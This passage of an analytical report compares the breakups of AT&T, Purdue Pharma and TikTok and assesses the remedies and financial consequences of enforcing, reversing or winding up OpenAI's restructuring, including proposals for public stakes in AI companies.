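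Greene supervised the settlement for another 12 years. It barred the regional companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services, so they repeatedly had to ask him for exceptions. Critics complained that one judge was setting policy for a national industry. Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act in 1996, and the companies then began to recombine. One of the seven, Southwestern Bell, eventually bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and took the AT&T name.

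#### Prices and innovation

Long-distance prices fell by roughly 40% in about six years, while local service became more expensive. It's hard to say how much the breakup contributed, because regulators were changing telephone charges at the same time. Long-distance calls had subsidised local service for decades. Regulators reduced the subsidy by cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid for local connections and adding a fixed monthly charge to customers' bills, which reached $3.50 a line by 1989. In *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States* (1993), the economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor argued that the lower connection fees could explain the whole fall in long-distance prices. If they were right, competition lowered prices much less than people usually think.

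The evidence on innovation is more favourable. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting rose by 19% after the breakup, and that companies unrelated to AT&T drove the increase. This fits the government's theory that AT&T had been keeping rivals out. But patents are a poor measure of basic research, which the old monopoly had funded heavily. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and patent counts can't show whether many smaller inventions made up for losing a laboratory that could afford such work.

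### Purdue Pharma

Purdue was a private company owned by members of the Sackler family. By 2019 it faced thousands of lawsuits over its part in the opioid epidemic, and that September it filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court reorganises its debts. The filing brought nearly all the claims into one court. Most claims did not specify an amount, but those that did totalled more than $40 trillion, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026).

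In a separate criminal case brought by the Justice Department, Purdue admitted in 2020 that it had misled drug regulators about its efforts to keep its pills off the black market and had paid doctors to prescribe them. The penalties came to $8.3 billion, but the department agreed to collect only $225 million if Purdue settled with its other creditors. Money that would have gone to the federal government could then go to states, local governments, tribes and victims.

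#### Why the first plan failed

A bankruptcy judge approved the first plan in September 2021. Purdue Pharma (2021) announced that its assets would go to a new company "dedicated to the public good" and that Purdue would cease to exist. The Sacklers were to give up the company and pay about $4.3 billion, which they later raised to as much as $6 billion. In return, they wanted protection from opioid lawsuits, including lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the deal.

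The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. A bankrupt company gets relief from its debts in return for putting everything it owns under the court's control. The plan would have given the family similar relief while letting it keep much of its fortune. A district court struck down the plan, and an appeals court revived it. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four, ruling that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who aren't bankrupt without the claimants' consent.

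After another year of mediation, the parties agreed on a plan under which creditors could choose whether to release the Sacklers from their claims. Those who refused would receive a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, written by Purdue's own lawyers, reports that more than 99% of voting creditors supported the plan. The court approved it in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026.

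The Supreme Court's decision delayed payments by almost two years while the opioid epidemic continued. But it strengthened the creditors' position, since the Sacklers now needed their agreement, and the family's maximum payment rose from $6 billion to $7 billion.

#### Who got what

Purdue's creditors will receive about $7.4 billion in cash, mostly through nine trusts. Governments will get most of it to treat and prevent addiction. Individual victims will share up to $865 million, or about 12% of the total, and Mulvihill reports expected payments of roughly $8,000 to $16,000 each. Some may get nothing because they can't find prescriptions that are decades old. Lawyers and other professionals have received over $1 billion in fees, more than all the individual victims will receive together, and the fees are still rising.

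The Sacklers paid $1.5 billion when the plan took effect and have 15 years to pay the rest. If the other $5.5 billion arrived in equal yearly instalments, the full $7 billion would be worth about $5.3 billion today at a discount rate of 5%. Between 2008 and 2018 the family took about $10.7 billion out of Purdue, and it says nearly half went to the business's taxes. By that account, the $5.3 billion is roughly what the family kept from those years, excluding any investment gains. Lawyers at Purdue's sentencing hearing said the family needed time to sell other businesses. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo, who sentenced Purdue in April 2026, gave another explanation: "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now." Prosecutors charged the company but no individual owner or employee.

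Purdue's business went to a new company, Knoa Pharma. About 450 employees moved with it, according to BriefGlance's *From Purdue's Ashes* (2026). That is the main advantage of this kind of bankruptcy for staff, because most of them would probably have lost their jobs in a liquidation.

The nonprofit Knoa Foundation owns all of Knoa Pharma. The structure is a little like OpenAI's, except that Knoa has no outside shareholders and no duty to maximise profit. Knoa Pharma (2026) says it will still make opioid painkillers but won't promote them, and will supply overdose and addiction medicines without profit. A court injunction restricts its opioid business, and Steve Bullock, a former governor of Montana, monitors its compliance. These rules are much easier to enforce than a general promise to benefit the public, because a monitor can check whether a company has promoted a drug.

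None of the foundation's three trustees or the company's four directors had worked with Purdue before. One trustee, David Saltzman, used to be a director of the company that manages the Hershey Trust. However, the interim chief executive, Marc Kesselman, was Purdue's chief legal officer, and BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026) reports that Purdue hired him in 2018 to manage its opioid litigation. Keeping someone who knows the business makes sense during a handover, but the choice of his successor will better show how much has changed. In mid-July 2026 a petition asking a higher court to intervene was still pending, according to BTW Media (2026).

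### TikTok

A US law enacted on 24 April 2024 made it illegal for app stores to distribute TikTok, or for internet companies to host it, after 270 days unless the president found that ByteDance had made a "qualified divestiture". To qualify, the divestiture had to remove TikTok's US operations from the control of a foreign adversary and end any "operational relationship" with their former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each user sees.

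Lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain data on roughly 170 million American users or influence what they watched. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices relied on the government's interest in protecting users' data from China and stressed that their analysis was narrow.

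#### A year of delays

ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline when the deadline arrived, then restored it after President-elect Donald Trump promised more time. The law allowed one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 123*. Trump instead postponed enforcement five times, according to his *Executive Order 14352* (2025).

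| Date of order | Enforcement delayed until |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The last order also directed the attorney general to assure app stores and hosting companies that they would face no penalties for the whole period. Each delay made the ban less believable, which probably helped ByteDance, because an owner who expects another extension can wait for better terms instead of accepting almost any offer.

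#### The joint venture

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, just over a year after the original deadline, and created a company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes the company's ownership.

| Owner | Stake |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle, a US software and cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US investment firm | 15% |
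| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | 15% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Other investors | 35.1% |

The "other investors" change the venture's ownership less than they seem to. Axios' *TikTok signs deal for U.S. unit after yearslong saga* (2025) reported that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would own nearly a third of the venture and, together with ByteDance, about half.

The joint venture stores American users' data on Oracle's servers, decides which content to remove, and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. TikTok's global business kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and its chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's seven-member board. According to Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, the result closely resembles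 a plan that ByteDance proposed in 2023 and American politicians rejected as inadequate. The biggest difference between the plan and the final deal is who owns the shares.

#### What the venture is worth

Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's US business at about $14 billion, though earlier estimates had been closer to $40 billion. One investor quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the price was a third of TikTok's true value. *Oracle's stake in TikTok US joint venture is worth roughly $2 billion* (Singh, 2026) gives the lower figure some support, since $2 billion for 15% implies a total of about $13 billion. But the $2 billion may only reflect what Oracle paid.

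The venture's shares are worth far less than the whole US business partly because ByteDance keeps a right to some of the profits. Fortune's other report on the deal (2025) cites a Bloomberg story reporting that the venture would pay ByteDance 20% of revenue and as much as half of its profits to use the algorithm. If the venture earned $100 of profit before paying this fee and ByteDance took half, ByteDance would get $50 from the licence and about $10 more as a 19.9% shareholder, leaving about $40 for everyone else.

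The buyers also seem to have agreed to pay the US government about $10 billion for arranging the deal, and had already paid $2.5 billion, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*. At a $14 billion valuation, the 80.1% that ByteDance doesn't own is worth about $11.2 billion. If its owners pay $10 billion on top of that, their total spending implies a valuation of about $26 billion for the whole venture. On those figures, the forced sale moved a large amount of value from ByteDance's shareholders to the US Treasury.

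#### Whether ByteDance gave up control

Trump's order found that the deal ended ByteDance's control and any operational relationship, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm licence. Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the venture in May that the licence was exactly the kind of relationship Congress meant to prohibit. Markey (2026) also doubted that the venture could check the software. The software contains an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had said in 2024 that reviewing it would take three years. Retraining the algorithm may help more than reviewing the code, but the venture had published few details. Oracle, which helps review the code for the government, also owns part of the venture.

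Few people can challenge the president's finding in court. Two shareholders in rival technology companies and a former ByteDance employee are trying, and their case was still open in November 2026. They allege that Trump rejected a legally compliant bid that was $6 billion higher, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The former employee says the deal reduced the value of his shares and caused him to lose his job. The government replies that they sued too late and lack standing, two of the objections that OpenAI raised against Musk.

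Users kept TikTok, which most of them probably cared about more than who owned it. But within days of the deal, some accused the new owners of suppressing criticism of Trump, and California's governor ordered an investigation. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. Transferring control of a recommendation algorithm does not stop the new owner from misusing it.

### What made each reorganisation possible

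| | AT&T | Purdue Pharma | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal power | Antitrust lawsuit | Bankruptcy, alongside a criminal case | A law threatening a ban |
| Time to completion | 9 years from the lawsuit | 6 years and 8 months from the filing | 21 months from the law |
| New owners | AT&T's existing shareholders | A nonprofit foundation | Investors, with 19.9% left to ByteDance |
| Supervision afterwards | A judge, for 12 years | An injunction and a monitor | The attorney general, with Oracle as security partner |

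AT&T's local companies already had their own lines, customers and staff, and most were separate corporations before the breakup. Leading AI companies are harder to divide because the same models, researchers and computing contracts support nearly all their products. xAI would be the easiest to detach legally, since it is still a subsidiary of SpaceX. Google, by contrast, has merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab. As with TikTok, a licence can outlast a change of owner. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and a new owner of OpenAI would probably have to honour them.

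**A continuing court.** Greene could settle disputes that nobody had foreseen in 1982. OpenAI has the closest equivalent, since its memorandum with California lets either side take a disagreement to a judge in San Francisco. But that judge would enforce only the agreed terms and has no general power to reorganise the company. No court has comparable supervision over the other three companies' mission commitments.

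**Insolvency.** Purdue's owners gave up the company because they could not keep it and also satisfy its creditors. No leading AI company is in that position while investors keep supplying tens of billions of dollars. But these companies have made such large computing commitments that this could change quickly if revenue stopped growing, and chip and cloud suppliers would then be among the most powerful creditors. A slow bankruptcy would also do more damage to an AI company than it did to Purdue, because staff could leave. Purdue could keep making pills during seven years of negotiations, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave within three days of Altman's dismissal.

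No American law requires the four companies to change owners or close. The TikTok law had force because TikTok depended on other companies, as these four do. They reach customers through app stores and often run their models in other companies' data centres, so a government could put pressure on those suppliers without seizing anything. But the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because a foreign adversary might obtain Americans' data, and that reasoning would not easily extend to a company whose owners are mostly American.

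## What restructuring or unwinding an AI lab would mean for investors, staff and the public

Several people and institutions could force a leading AI company to change. An attorney general can go to court, a guardian such as the OpenAI Foundation can replace directors, creditors can push a company into bankruptcy, and Congress can pass a law.

### Six remedies

The table runs from the least disruptive remedy to the most disruptive and applies each one to OpenAI.

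| Remedy | Who could order it | Grounds | Effect on control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce existing commitments | A court, if an attorney general sues | Breach of the October 2025 terms or of charity directors' duties | The Foundation keeps its powers and has to use them properly |
| Replace or separate the boards | The Foundation; a court, for the charity's directors | The Foundation's own judgement; serious breach of duty | Different people hold the same powers |
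| Move more equity to a charity or public fund | A court, the parties to a settlement, or Congress | An unfair price for the charity; a new tax | Small, unless the shares bring many votes |
| Return to an earlier structure | A court | Breach of charitable trust | The nonprofit manages the business again |
| Divide or sell the business | OpenAI Group's board with the Foundation's approval; an antitrust court; Congress | A good offer; an illegal monopoly; a new law | Passes to the new owners |
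| Wind it up | OpenAI Group's board and shareholders; a Delaware court; a bankruptcy court | Their own choice; abuse of corporate powers; unpaid debts | Passes to a liquidator or trustee |

Enforcement does not require a change of ownership. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Proving a commercial motive would be hard because the committee meets in private, so the group wants it to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. Delaware could act as well as California, since its Department of Justice also receives advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance.

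The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors without going to court. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board and would be voting on their own seats, so they are the people least likely to make the change, even though they have the clearest power to do so. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation sees "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement, LAist reports. Fully separating the boards would require each of the nine to give up one seat. This would cost investors little, although a separate board would need its own technical staff to avoid depending on management for information.

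A court could restore the nonprofit's direct control of the business, the earlier caps on investors' profits, or both. Restoring control alone would take no shares from anyone, but it could be expensive if the court turned the corporation back into a partnership, because US tax law generally treats that change as a sale of everything the company owns. At the federal rate of 21%, tax on $852 billion would be about $179 billion, before deductions for past losses and what the assets cost. A court could avoid this tax by keeping the corporation and rewriting its certificate to put the mission first in every decision.

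Unwinding the recapitalisation could also remove protections that the attorneys general won in 2025. The Next Web noted that a victory for Musk, who asked for this, would have put California's safety conditions in doubt. To avoid that, a court order would have to preserve the conditions while cancelling the deal they came with.

If the Foundation approved a sale of OpenAI Group at $852 billion, it would receive about $190 billion but lose its power to halt releases, unless the buyer agreed to preserve that power. Very few companies could afford that price, and most of them are large technology companies. Splitting OpenAI into a ChatGPT company and a research lab would avoid the search for a buyer, but both would want the same models.

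Winding up is the only remedy that ends OpenAI Group. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but a court would probably want evidence of very serious misconduct before closing a business this large. Insolvency is the more plausible route. Creditors could force OpenAI Group into bankruptcy, but not the Foundation, because it is a charity.

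Fewer of these remedies are available at the other companies. Anthropic's trustees can replace some directors, and shareholders can sue over its public benefit obligations, but no charity has a claim to more of its equity. Alphabet and SpaceX have no body charged with protecting a mission and no earlier charitable structure to restore, so only antitrust law, new legislation and bankruptcy remain.

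### OpenAI at $852 billion

Since November, investors have been buying into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, but its spring 2026 round is the latest completed one and the terms are better known. The example starts from these reported facts:

- Investors committed $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.
- In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%.

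It also assumes that all shares have the same value, that all the committed money arrives, that OpenAI has issued no other shares since October 2025, and that the remedy doesn't change the company's total value.

#### Another 10% for the Foundation

If a settlement raised the Foundation's stake by ten percentage points, from 22.3% to 32.3%, it would transfer 10% of $852 billion, or $85.2 billion, to the Foundation. OpenAI Group could do this by giving the Foundation new shares equal to 14.8% of the existing number, which would shrink every other shareholder's percentage stake by 12.9%.

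| Owner | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $189.8 billion (22.3%) | $275.0 billion (32.3%) | +$85.2 billion |
| Microsoft | $197.1 billion (23.1%) | $171.7 billion (20.2%) | −$25.4 billion |
| Staff and other investors | $343.1 billion (40.3%) | $299.0 billion (35.1%) | −$44.1 billion |
| Buyers in the spring 2026 round | $122.0 billion (14.3%) | $106.3 billion (12.5%) | −$15.7 billion |

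Issuing new shares is simple, but it dilutes the stakes of the 2026 buyers, who had no part in the deal. If only the earlier owners gave up existing shares instead, they would lose 15.8% of their holdings and the 2026 buyers would lose nothing.

The extra shares would also strengthen the Foundation's control. The other shareholders now need about 86% of their own votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation held 32.3%, they would need more than 98%.

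The most important assumption is that OpenAI keeps its value. If the dispute drove away customers, staff or lenders and the company's value fell to $588 billion, the Foundation's larger stake would be worth the same as its current, smaller one. The remedy would therefore leave the Foundation financially better off as long as it reduced OpenAI's value by less than 31%.

#### Restoring the profit caps

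Nobody outside OpenAI knows the total of the old caps. Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion, but thinks it was too low. On the assumptions above, Microsoft, staff and the other pre-2026 owners now hold shares worth $540 billion. If the caps limited these owners to $272 billion in total, restoring the caps would take at least $268 billion from them. If the total were twice Levine's estimate, it would be just above the current value of their shares, and they would mainly lose future growth.

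The 2026 buyers never had a cap, so they raise a different problem. They paid for a chance of an enormous return, and a cap would remove part of what they bought. The table uses invented odds for an investor who paid $1 billion and would face a cap of five times that amount. It ignores the delay before any payment.

| Outcome | Chance | Without a cap | With a five-fold cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
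| Poor | 60% | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Fair | 35% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Enormous | 5% | $10.6 billion | $5 billion |
| **Average** | | **$1 billion** | **$0.72 billion** |

An investor who paid $1 billion now holds shares worth $720 million. OpenAI could refund the $280 million difference or reprice the investment by giving the investor about 60% more shares, which would dilute every other shareholder, including the Foundation.

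Refunds would be hard to pay. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to pay part of their money in instalments, the last due on 1 October. If they paid on time, OpenAI has received about $87 billion of the $122 billion, and the rest is Amazon's conditional money. Refunding 28% of the $87 billion would cost about $24 billion, and refunding all of it would cost slightly more than the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 combined, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

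A court could instead restore the caps only for people who held capped interests before October 2025. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that OpenAI may have needed to offer new investors uncapped shares, but had no need to give past investors "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing". But OpenAI gave everyone the same type of ordinary stock. While the company is private, it can still trace most of the earlier holders' shares through its own records. After a listing, those shares would mix with everyone else's, so this remedy probably has to come before OpenAI goes public.

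### Investors

A falling valuation might not hurt all investors equally. OpenAI says its shares participate proportionally in its success, but its certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares out of 23.4 billion shares in total, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. This doesn't prove that any investor has a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before other shareholders, because companies don't have to issue every share they authorise and preferred shares don't all carry the same rights.

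In a forced sale, the OpenAI Foundation's proceeds would depend partly on whether the 2026 buyers have a right to their money back first. Suppose OpenAI sold for $300 billion. If all shares ranked equally, the 2026 buyers would get $43 billion and the Foundation $67 billion. If the buyers had a right to their $122 billion back first, the Foundation would get about $46 billion. An attorney general considering a sale or closure should find out the terms before estimating what the Foundation would receive.

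Investors with a right to a refund would use it only if their shares were worth less than they had paid. Mowshowitz made this point about the 2024 investors, who reportedly had the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure. They had invested at a valuation under $200 billion, and by October 2025 the company was worth $500 billion. An unwinding could lower the share price enough to make refund rights valuable again, and OpenAI would then face demands for cash when raising more was hardest.

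Any compulsory transfer would lead to lawsuits. Early investors would have a weaker complaint than later ones, because OpenAI told the early investors in writing that its mission came before their returns. The 2026 investors bought in after two attorneys general had let the recapitalisation close. According to Axios, they include individuals, who put in $3 billion. Those individuals are less able than Microsoft to absorb a loss or wait through years of appeals.

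### Staff

Employees usually earn shares over several years and must stay at the company until the shares vest to keep them. In the 10% example, an employee with $2 million of vested shares and $3 million of unvested shares would lose about $260,000 on the vested shares and $390,000 on the unvested ones. OpenAI could replace the losses with new grants, but these would further dilute other owners.

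Tax can make the loss worse. In the United States, employees typically owe income tax on the value of shares when they receive them. Someone who received $1 million of shares and was taxed at 40% would owe $400,000, even if a remedy later cut the shares' value to $871,000. After selling, the employee could deduct the loss from other investment gains, but from only $3,000 of ordinary income a year.

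Unvested shares are a company's main means of keeping its staff, so employees can leave more easily if those shares lose value. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and no court can order researchers to stay. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. They could now also join Anthropic, whose shares they could sell on a stock exchange.

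A leaked ownership table lists Altman with no equity, according to The VC Corner, though the table is labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and is not an official disclosure. If it is right, moving shares to the Foundation would cost his employees far more than it would cost him.

### Lenders and computing suppliers

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $150 million a day, according to Financial Times figures reported by Radar Digital. It also expects to borrow. A lawsuit that put its ownership in doubt could harm the company long before a ruling, because lenders and investors can wait for the outcome before providing money.

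The company had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion in spring 2026, according to Converge Digest. That would cover about a month of losses at the third-quarter rate. Loan agreements commonly let lenders stop lending or demand early repayment when control of a company changes. An order to replace the owner would therefore need the lenders' agreement or new money to repay them.

Computing contracts are a much larger obligation. OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to suppliers that include Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. If OpenAI closed, the suppliers could rent much of the capacity to other customers, so they would lose less than the full value of the contracts. If they still lost 20%, their claims would come to $133 billion, all ranking ahead of the shareholders. If a liquidator then raised only $100 billion from OpenAI's assets, the Foundation's $190 billion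 stake would be worth nothing.

SoftBank funded part of its OpenAI investment with a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term money arrives, according to Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain*, which cites CNBC. The same unofficial table puts SoftBank's holding at about $99 billion. If OpenAI's value collapsed, SoftBank could lose its investment and still owe the money it borrowed to make it.

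### The public

An extra $85 billion in shares would make the Foundation a much larger charity. If it sold them and spent 5% of the proceeds each year, it could give away about $4.3 billion annually, more than four times the minimum it promised for its first full year of grants. It would have to sell the shares gradually, and until it had sold them, its new wealth would depend on OpenAI's success.

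Most users would notice nothing if a court enforced the existing terms or the Foundation replaced a few directors, but they would notice a closure. OpenAI's systems were already processing more than 15 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a minute for outside developers in spring 2026, according to Converge Digest. Hospitals, software companies and others that build on those systems would need months to test a replacement. Competitors could eventually take over the work because the data centres would still exist, but they would first have to rent the capacity and move customers across. A bankruptcy court could keep the service running in the meantime if somebody paid for the computing.

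#### Model weights and safety teams

If OpenAI were liquidated, its model weights, the numbers its models learned during training, would be among its most valuable assets. A liquidator would ordinarily try to get creditors a high price for them. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model, and no court can be sure of recovering every copy after a leak. The federal government can block many foreign purchases on security grounds, but it has no equally general power to reject an American buyer that is careless about safety.

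Deleting the weights would prevent a dangerous sale, but it would also destroy much of what creditors and the charity hoped to recover. The models might survive anyway, because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025), and bankruptcy law gives licensees some protection when the licensor fails. Any plan to close a lab should therefore start by finding every copy, naming a custodian, and setting aside money for the people who guard the weights.

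Safety teams are just as easy to lose. The Safety and Security Committee depends on OpenAI Group for the staff who test models and monitor them afterwards, and these people can quickly find work elsewhere. If they left during a long dispute, the committee would keep its legal power but lose much of its ability to judge when to use it. Paying them to stay would cost very little compared with the sums in dispute.

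#### Less careful developers

Opponents of strong action often warn that if a responsible company slows down, a less careful one will take its place. How much this matters depends on who gains from OpenAI's troubles. If its researchers and computing capacity went mainly to Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute graded slightly higher than OpenAI in 2025, the public would not obviously be less safe. If they went to xAI, which got a lower grade, or to developers beyond the reach of American courts, the public probably would be less safe.

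The warning applies most strongly to closing only one company. Closure would release thousands of skilled people and a vast amount of computing power to competitors within months, without making those competitors more careful. Stricter enforcement would keep the people and computing power inside a company that an attorney general can already supervise.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Two plans for public ownership appeared in 2026, neither of which would close a company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to take a half stake in each of the largest AI companies, while OpenAI has discussed voluntarily giving the government a small stake.

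| | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | OpenAI's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Sanders, an independent from Vermont | OpenAI, in talks with the Trump administration |
| Public stake | 50% | 5%, according to press reports |
| Which companies | Those with more than $200 million of receipts from AI or advanced robotics | OpenAI, and other labs if they agree |
| Control | Votes and board representatives | Not announced |
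| Benefit to the public | Direct payments and social spending | A public wealth fund, with details undecided |
| Status | Introduced on 18 June 2026 | Very preliminary in July 2026 |

#### The Sanders bill

A company would pay Sanders's tax once, in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the centre-right American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 more to the Treasury, leaving the government with half of the 200 shares. The bill would override company rules that normally require directors or shareholders to approve new stock.

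Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The fund's representatives on company boards would have to pursue goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when these conflicted with profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This goes much further than a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests.

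At a valuation of $852 billion, the fund's half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion. But issuing the new shares would dilute every existing owner. Unless the final law exempted charities, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to 11.1%, a loss of about $95 billion. American Action Forum reports that the tax covers all share classes. If those include Class N, the government could get half of the stock that now lets the Foundation choose OpenAI Group's directors, weakening the public control that the charity already provides.

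Sanders's office estimates that the whole fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. OpenAI is losing money and pays no dividends, so the fund would have to get cash from more profitable companies or by selling some of its shares every year.

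The bill would also require AI businesses to separate from their parents' other activities within 90 days and bar them from sharing directors or officers with those parents, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. AT&T took about eight times as long to carry out its settlement. Google would have to detach an AI lab that supports much of its business, and SpaceX would have to detach xAI.

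Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it under the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

#### OpenAI's 5% offer

The 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government would be worth $42.6 billion at the spring valuation (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). The government would pay nothing for it. OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and Fortune (2026) reports industry estimates that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. If OpenAI issued new shares, the Foundation's stake would lose about $9.5 billion in value.

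A small stake gives the public some money and very little power, and it gives the government a reason to want a higher share price. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials would have a financial interest when they decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute that the government, which already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, could not stay neutral as an owner.

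Sanders's bill partly answers this objection by requiring the fund's representatives to put public goals ahead of profit. But annual payments to every American would give many voters a reason to oppose anything that reduced the payments, including a costly pause. American Action Forum adds that representatives with the same instructions on every board could lead rival companies to coordinate. Some coordination on safety might be welcome, since competition is a common reason for not slowing down, but coordination on prices would be harmful.

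The government could gain influence over some decisions without a large investment. The Trump administration took a "golden share", which carries veto rights, as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A similar share in an AI company could carry a veto over dangerous releases and no claim on profits. This would remove the financial conflict of interest but leave the political one, because an administration could use the veto to reward or punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

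### Whether to unwind OpenAI's restructuring

The best argument for unwinding is that the nonprofit's control was part of its purpose, so its directors could never sell that control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in 2025 that control over how AGI is developed mattered so much to the mission that removing it would breach the directors' duty to the public. On this view no payment would be large enough, just as a charity founded to protect a forest can't fulfil its purpose by selling the trees at a good price. The letter opposed OpenAI's earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special control. Its argument applies less strongly to the final deal, but the nonprofit still lost its authority over AGI.

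Mowshowitz estimates that the recapitalisation took more than $250 billion from the charity, and perhaps over $500 billion. If the attorneys general let that stand, other companies may conclude that they can make generous promises while they need public trust and drop those promises once they become expensive. Mowshowitz expects pressure on the Foundation's remaining powers to continue.

OpenAI has long disputed the premise, and told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. But the best case against unwinding is that the charity could win in court and still end up worse off. This argument doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, its safety powers matter only while OpenAI develops leading models, and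 both could disappear if staff left and lenders withdrew. Recent investors and employees who had no role in the deal would also bear some of the losses.

That argument is convincing against closure and caps on everyone, but much weaker against giving the Foundation more shares, which would require neither refunds nor a new management structure. Investors would object to losing 12.9%, but OpenAI's price rose by more than three times that percentage between March and November 2026. Such a transfer would probably not destroy the company if the parties agreed on it quickly.

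Stricter enforcement is an option between reversal and inaction. In its September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) again described the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions as the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the recapitalisation a theft, thinks the control terms could matter more than the lost profits if the Foundation uses them well and they last. The attorneys general could press for a fuller separation of the two boards, permanent staff for the safety committee, written reasons for major release decisions, and disclosure of the warrant's terms. None of these measures would take shares from investors or interrupt ChatGPT.

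Enforcement is the best choice on present evidence because it addresses the danger that most concerns the public at a small fraction of the cost of unwinding. It would not return any of the charity's lost profits, and it relies on officials who have already struggled to get information from OpenAI. If Bonta's lawsuit produced evidence that the Foundation's directors knew of serious risks and ignored them to protect growth, better record-keeping would be inadequate, and a court would have good reason to replace the directors. The case for more equity is separate and more urgent, since OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027 and each new group of shareholders will make a transfer harder to arrange.
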